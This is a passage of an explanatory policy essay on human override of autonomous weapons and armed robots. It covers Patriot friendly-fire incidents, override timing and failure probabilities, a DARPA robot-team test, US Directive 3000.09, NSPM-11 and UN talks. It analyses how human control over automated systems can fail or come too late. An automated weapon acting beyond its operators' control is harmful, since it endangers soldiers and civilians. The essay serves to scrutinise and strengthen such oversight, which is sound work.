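The best-known example is the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by most accounts because it had misclassified them as missiles. A crew in that position may be alert and have a working cancel button but see no reason to press it. They need evidence that does not come from the same software, such as another radar's track or a call from a headquarters that knows where its own aircraft are.

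Armies also do not always plan to monitor automated systems in use, and an operator is unlikely to notice an error in a system that nobody has been assigned to watch. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on a survey of ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects. Some were at an early stage, and they included planning tools as well as weapons.

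#### Deciding to act

An operator who trusts the automation too much may see an error and explain it away. Supporters of overrides can answer that training can change this, especially if commanders don't punish needless interventions. They can also point out that an override usually disrupts the mission less than an emergency stop. If the operator can take control of the gun from the software while the robot keeps driving, she can reasonably do so on weaker evidence.

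Operator override is a good safeguard when the robot faces one possible target, but a weaker one when many arrive together. Suppose what appear to be 20 drones approach a base within a minute and an automatic gun is shooting them down. The operator has three seconds for each, so she can't examine them all. If she suspects that one of the 20 is a friendly helicopter and the only override switches the gun off, she has to risk either the helicopter or the base.

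A better override would let the operator protect one object on the screen while letting the gun fire at the rest. She would still have to pick out the right object, but she could act on a suspicion without disarming the base.

#### Arriving in time

In *Robotics revolutionary*, Roth (2017) interviewed Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09. Scharre said Patriot has four automatic modes because a person may sometimes be too slow. He called this risky and dangerous, but thought it might be necessary.

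His explanation creates a problem for anyone who relies on an override. An operator who is too slow to approve a shot will usually be too slow to examine and cancel it. The override comes too late to stop the weapon's first mistake, but it may still stop the next one, which matters a great deal if the weapon is about to fire again.

Supporters can respond that not every automated function has to be fast. In the earlier example, a turret turning at 30 degrees a second swung about 31 degrees before the stop command took effect. If automatic tracking could turn the gun at only 5 degrees a second, it would swing about 5 degrees in the same time. That would probably be fast enough for a robot guarding a crossroads against infantry, but a robot shooting at fast drones would have to turn its gun faster.

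Directive 3000.09's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires a design that lets the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the stop command consistently arrives too late, the weapon doesn't meet this definition, however many override controls it has. Because the definition covers the weapon's design, testers should still time the override with a tired operator and a poor link.

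#### Leaving a safe result

Cancelling an automated action can leave the machine in an unsafe state. Suppose a gunner switches off automatic tracking while her stick is pushed to the left. If manual control takes over immediately, the gun swings left. It would be much safer for the turret to stop and respond to the stick only after she has let it return to the centre.

Being safer than doing nothing is reason enough for an operator to use an override in the moment, but it is a poor standard for a designer, who has months to make sure that pressing the button doesn't start a new unintended movement. Where a weapon is protecting people, even a perfect override leaves them unprotected until someone takes over their defense.

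### Four steps at 90%

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds 90% of the time. If they are independent, they all succeed together

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

or about 66% of the time. The override would fail to correct about one error in three. Making one step perfect would raise the total only to 73%. To reach 90% overall, every step would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

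The steps are probably not independent, because the same conditions affect several of them. Suppose half of all errors happen in quiet conditions, where each step succeeds 99% of the time, and half happen under attack, where each step succeeds 81% of the time. Each step still averages 90%, and the override works about 70% of the time overall, slightly more often than before. But it works about 96% of the time in quiet conditions and only about 43% of the time under attack.

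If four steps each succeed 90% of the time, all four could succeed together anywhere from 60% to 90% of the time. The rate is 90% if the failures all fall on the same occasions, and 60% if they never coincide. A tester can avoid this uncertainty by measuring each step only on the occasions when the earlier ones succeeded. If each of those rates is 90%, all four steps succeed together 66% of the time, whether or not they are independent.

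An override can still be useful despite these numbers. If the automation makes a serious error in 1 engagement out of 1,000, an override that corrects 66% of errors reduces the rate to about 1 in 2,900. Supporters can fairly say that no safeguard is perfect and that the weapon's own error rate matters too. But the numbers do undermine the claim that a weapon needs less testing because somebody can always step in.

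Under the same assumptions, requiring the operator's approval before each attack stops more errors than an override. She still has to notice the error and decide to refuse, but the weapon cannot fire until she approves, so timing and the aftermath matter far less. If she succeeds at each of these two steps 90% of the time, she stops 81% of errors. This advantage disappears if she approves attacks out of habit. If she notices only 70% of errors because she has hundreds of requests to review, she stops 63%, slightly fewer than with the override.

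### Four robots at Fort Knox

In mid-October 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested four ground vehicles at Fort Knox in Kentucky. The vehicles crossed rolling country as a team, searched for enemy forces, and detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats. A human operator "has to approve any type of engagement", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

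The rule requiring approval before a vehicle fires gives the operator control over firing, but the vehicle can still run over a soldier. The rule doesn't establish whether she could also halt one vehicle's driving, one turret's tracking or the movement of the whole team.

Supervising four vehicles also makes it harder to notice an error. As an example with invented figures, suppose the operator watches each vehicle's video feed for five seconds in turn, so a full round takes 20 seconds. If one turret makes an unintended movement lasting two seconds, she has a 35% chance of seeing any part of it. An alarm could improve the odds, but an operator who watched a single robot continuously would not have this problem.

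Stopping one vehicle can endanger the others. In the 2025 US Navy test, a drone boat stalled and a second one struck it at speed. If the operator stops the lead robot on a narrow track, the software should make the robots behind it stop or go round.

Stopping one vehicle may also fail to stop the attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone or munition that does the damage. This makes good sense for a team of robots. If the software has wrongly marked a civilian van as a target and the operator stops the nearest robot, the software might assign the van to another. The operator needs one command that stops a vehicle and another that makes the whole team drop a target. No published account of the Fort Knox test establishes whether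 its operator had either command.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers armed platforms, including remotely operated ones, but not unarmed platforms. Ordinary safety rules therefore apply when an unarmed logistics robot moves unexpectedly and hits a soldier.

The directive mainly addresses "unintended engagements", which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The term also covers unacceptable collateral damage. If a turret swings towards a technician without firing, this is an unintended movement but not an unintended engagement. The directive covers such movements separately, by requiring designers to follow the military's system-safety standard.

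Even for engagements, the department requires weapons to reduce unintended ones only to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not to the lowest possible level. Some such qualification is unavoidable, because a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless. However, it leaves officials to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

The directive's requirements for controls are sensible but general. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, which should distinguish their actions from the system's. It must also give them "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. Designers of military AI must make it possible to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The directive sets no time limits for these functions, so a control that takes ten seconds to deactivate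 a turret could still meet the requirement for clear procedures.

US defence policy doesn't require a human to approve each attack. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted about the 2012 version. That version and its update instead call for "appropriate levels of human judgment". US diplomats said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. The policy allows an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises if the weapon passes review.

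Senior officials normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised weapons that attack only equipment to defend people or remotely piloted vehicles. A robot that automatically shoots at incoming drones while its operator supervises could therefore be exempt, but one that automatically shoots at people could not.

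For bases and crewed vehicles, the exemption covers defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", when an operator has the least time to override anything. The department presumably reasons that waiting could be fatal and that destroying a drone by mistake is less serious than killing a person. But a crewed friendly aircraft is also equipment, so the exemption offers less protection than it appears to.

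The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. Limiting waivers seems wise, since SWORDS was also an urgent project.

#### The pending revision

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued by the White House on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still not public on 26 September, according to a Washington Post report cited in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*. It does not seem to have appeared since, so the 2023 version is the latest public one.

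The president's memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition includes noticing and acting on an error, but it doesn't require the action to come in time or leave the weapon safe. The memorandum also forbids arrangements that would let a company disable a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that discovered a dangerous fault therefore could not switch off the robot on its own, so the army would need to be able to stop it with its own override.

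US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that hastily revising the current directive could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. He wrote that the directive ensures that weapons "allow for termination". That is a fair summary, although in some of the cases the directive describes, the weapon ends the engagement by itself. A useful revision would specify which engagements an operator must be able to end, and how quickly.

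### The UN talks

Countries have not agreed on international rules for overrides. They have not even agreed on what an autonomous weapon is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). They are discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers.

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding treaty.

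Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block them. The two-year mandate keeps a binding treaty possible but doesn't make it much more likely.

In September, American and Russian diplomats led about 15 hours of late changes to the draft, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Segye Ilbo. The changes reportedly removed requirements that a human review targets selected by AI before an attack and that the weapons work predictably and reliably. The report relies on anonymous sources, and neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

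If the final instrument leaves out human review, an override may be the only way for a person to stop a particular attack. The override would be less useful without predictability, because an operator can't recognise a wrong movement unless she knows roughly what the right one looks like. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people. For an armed ground robot, the ban on targeting people would matter more, since it would rule out automatic fire at infantry however good the operator's override was.
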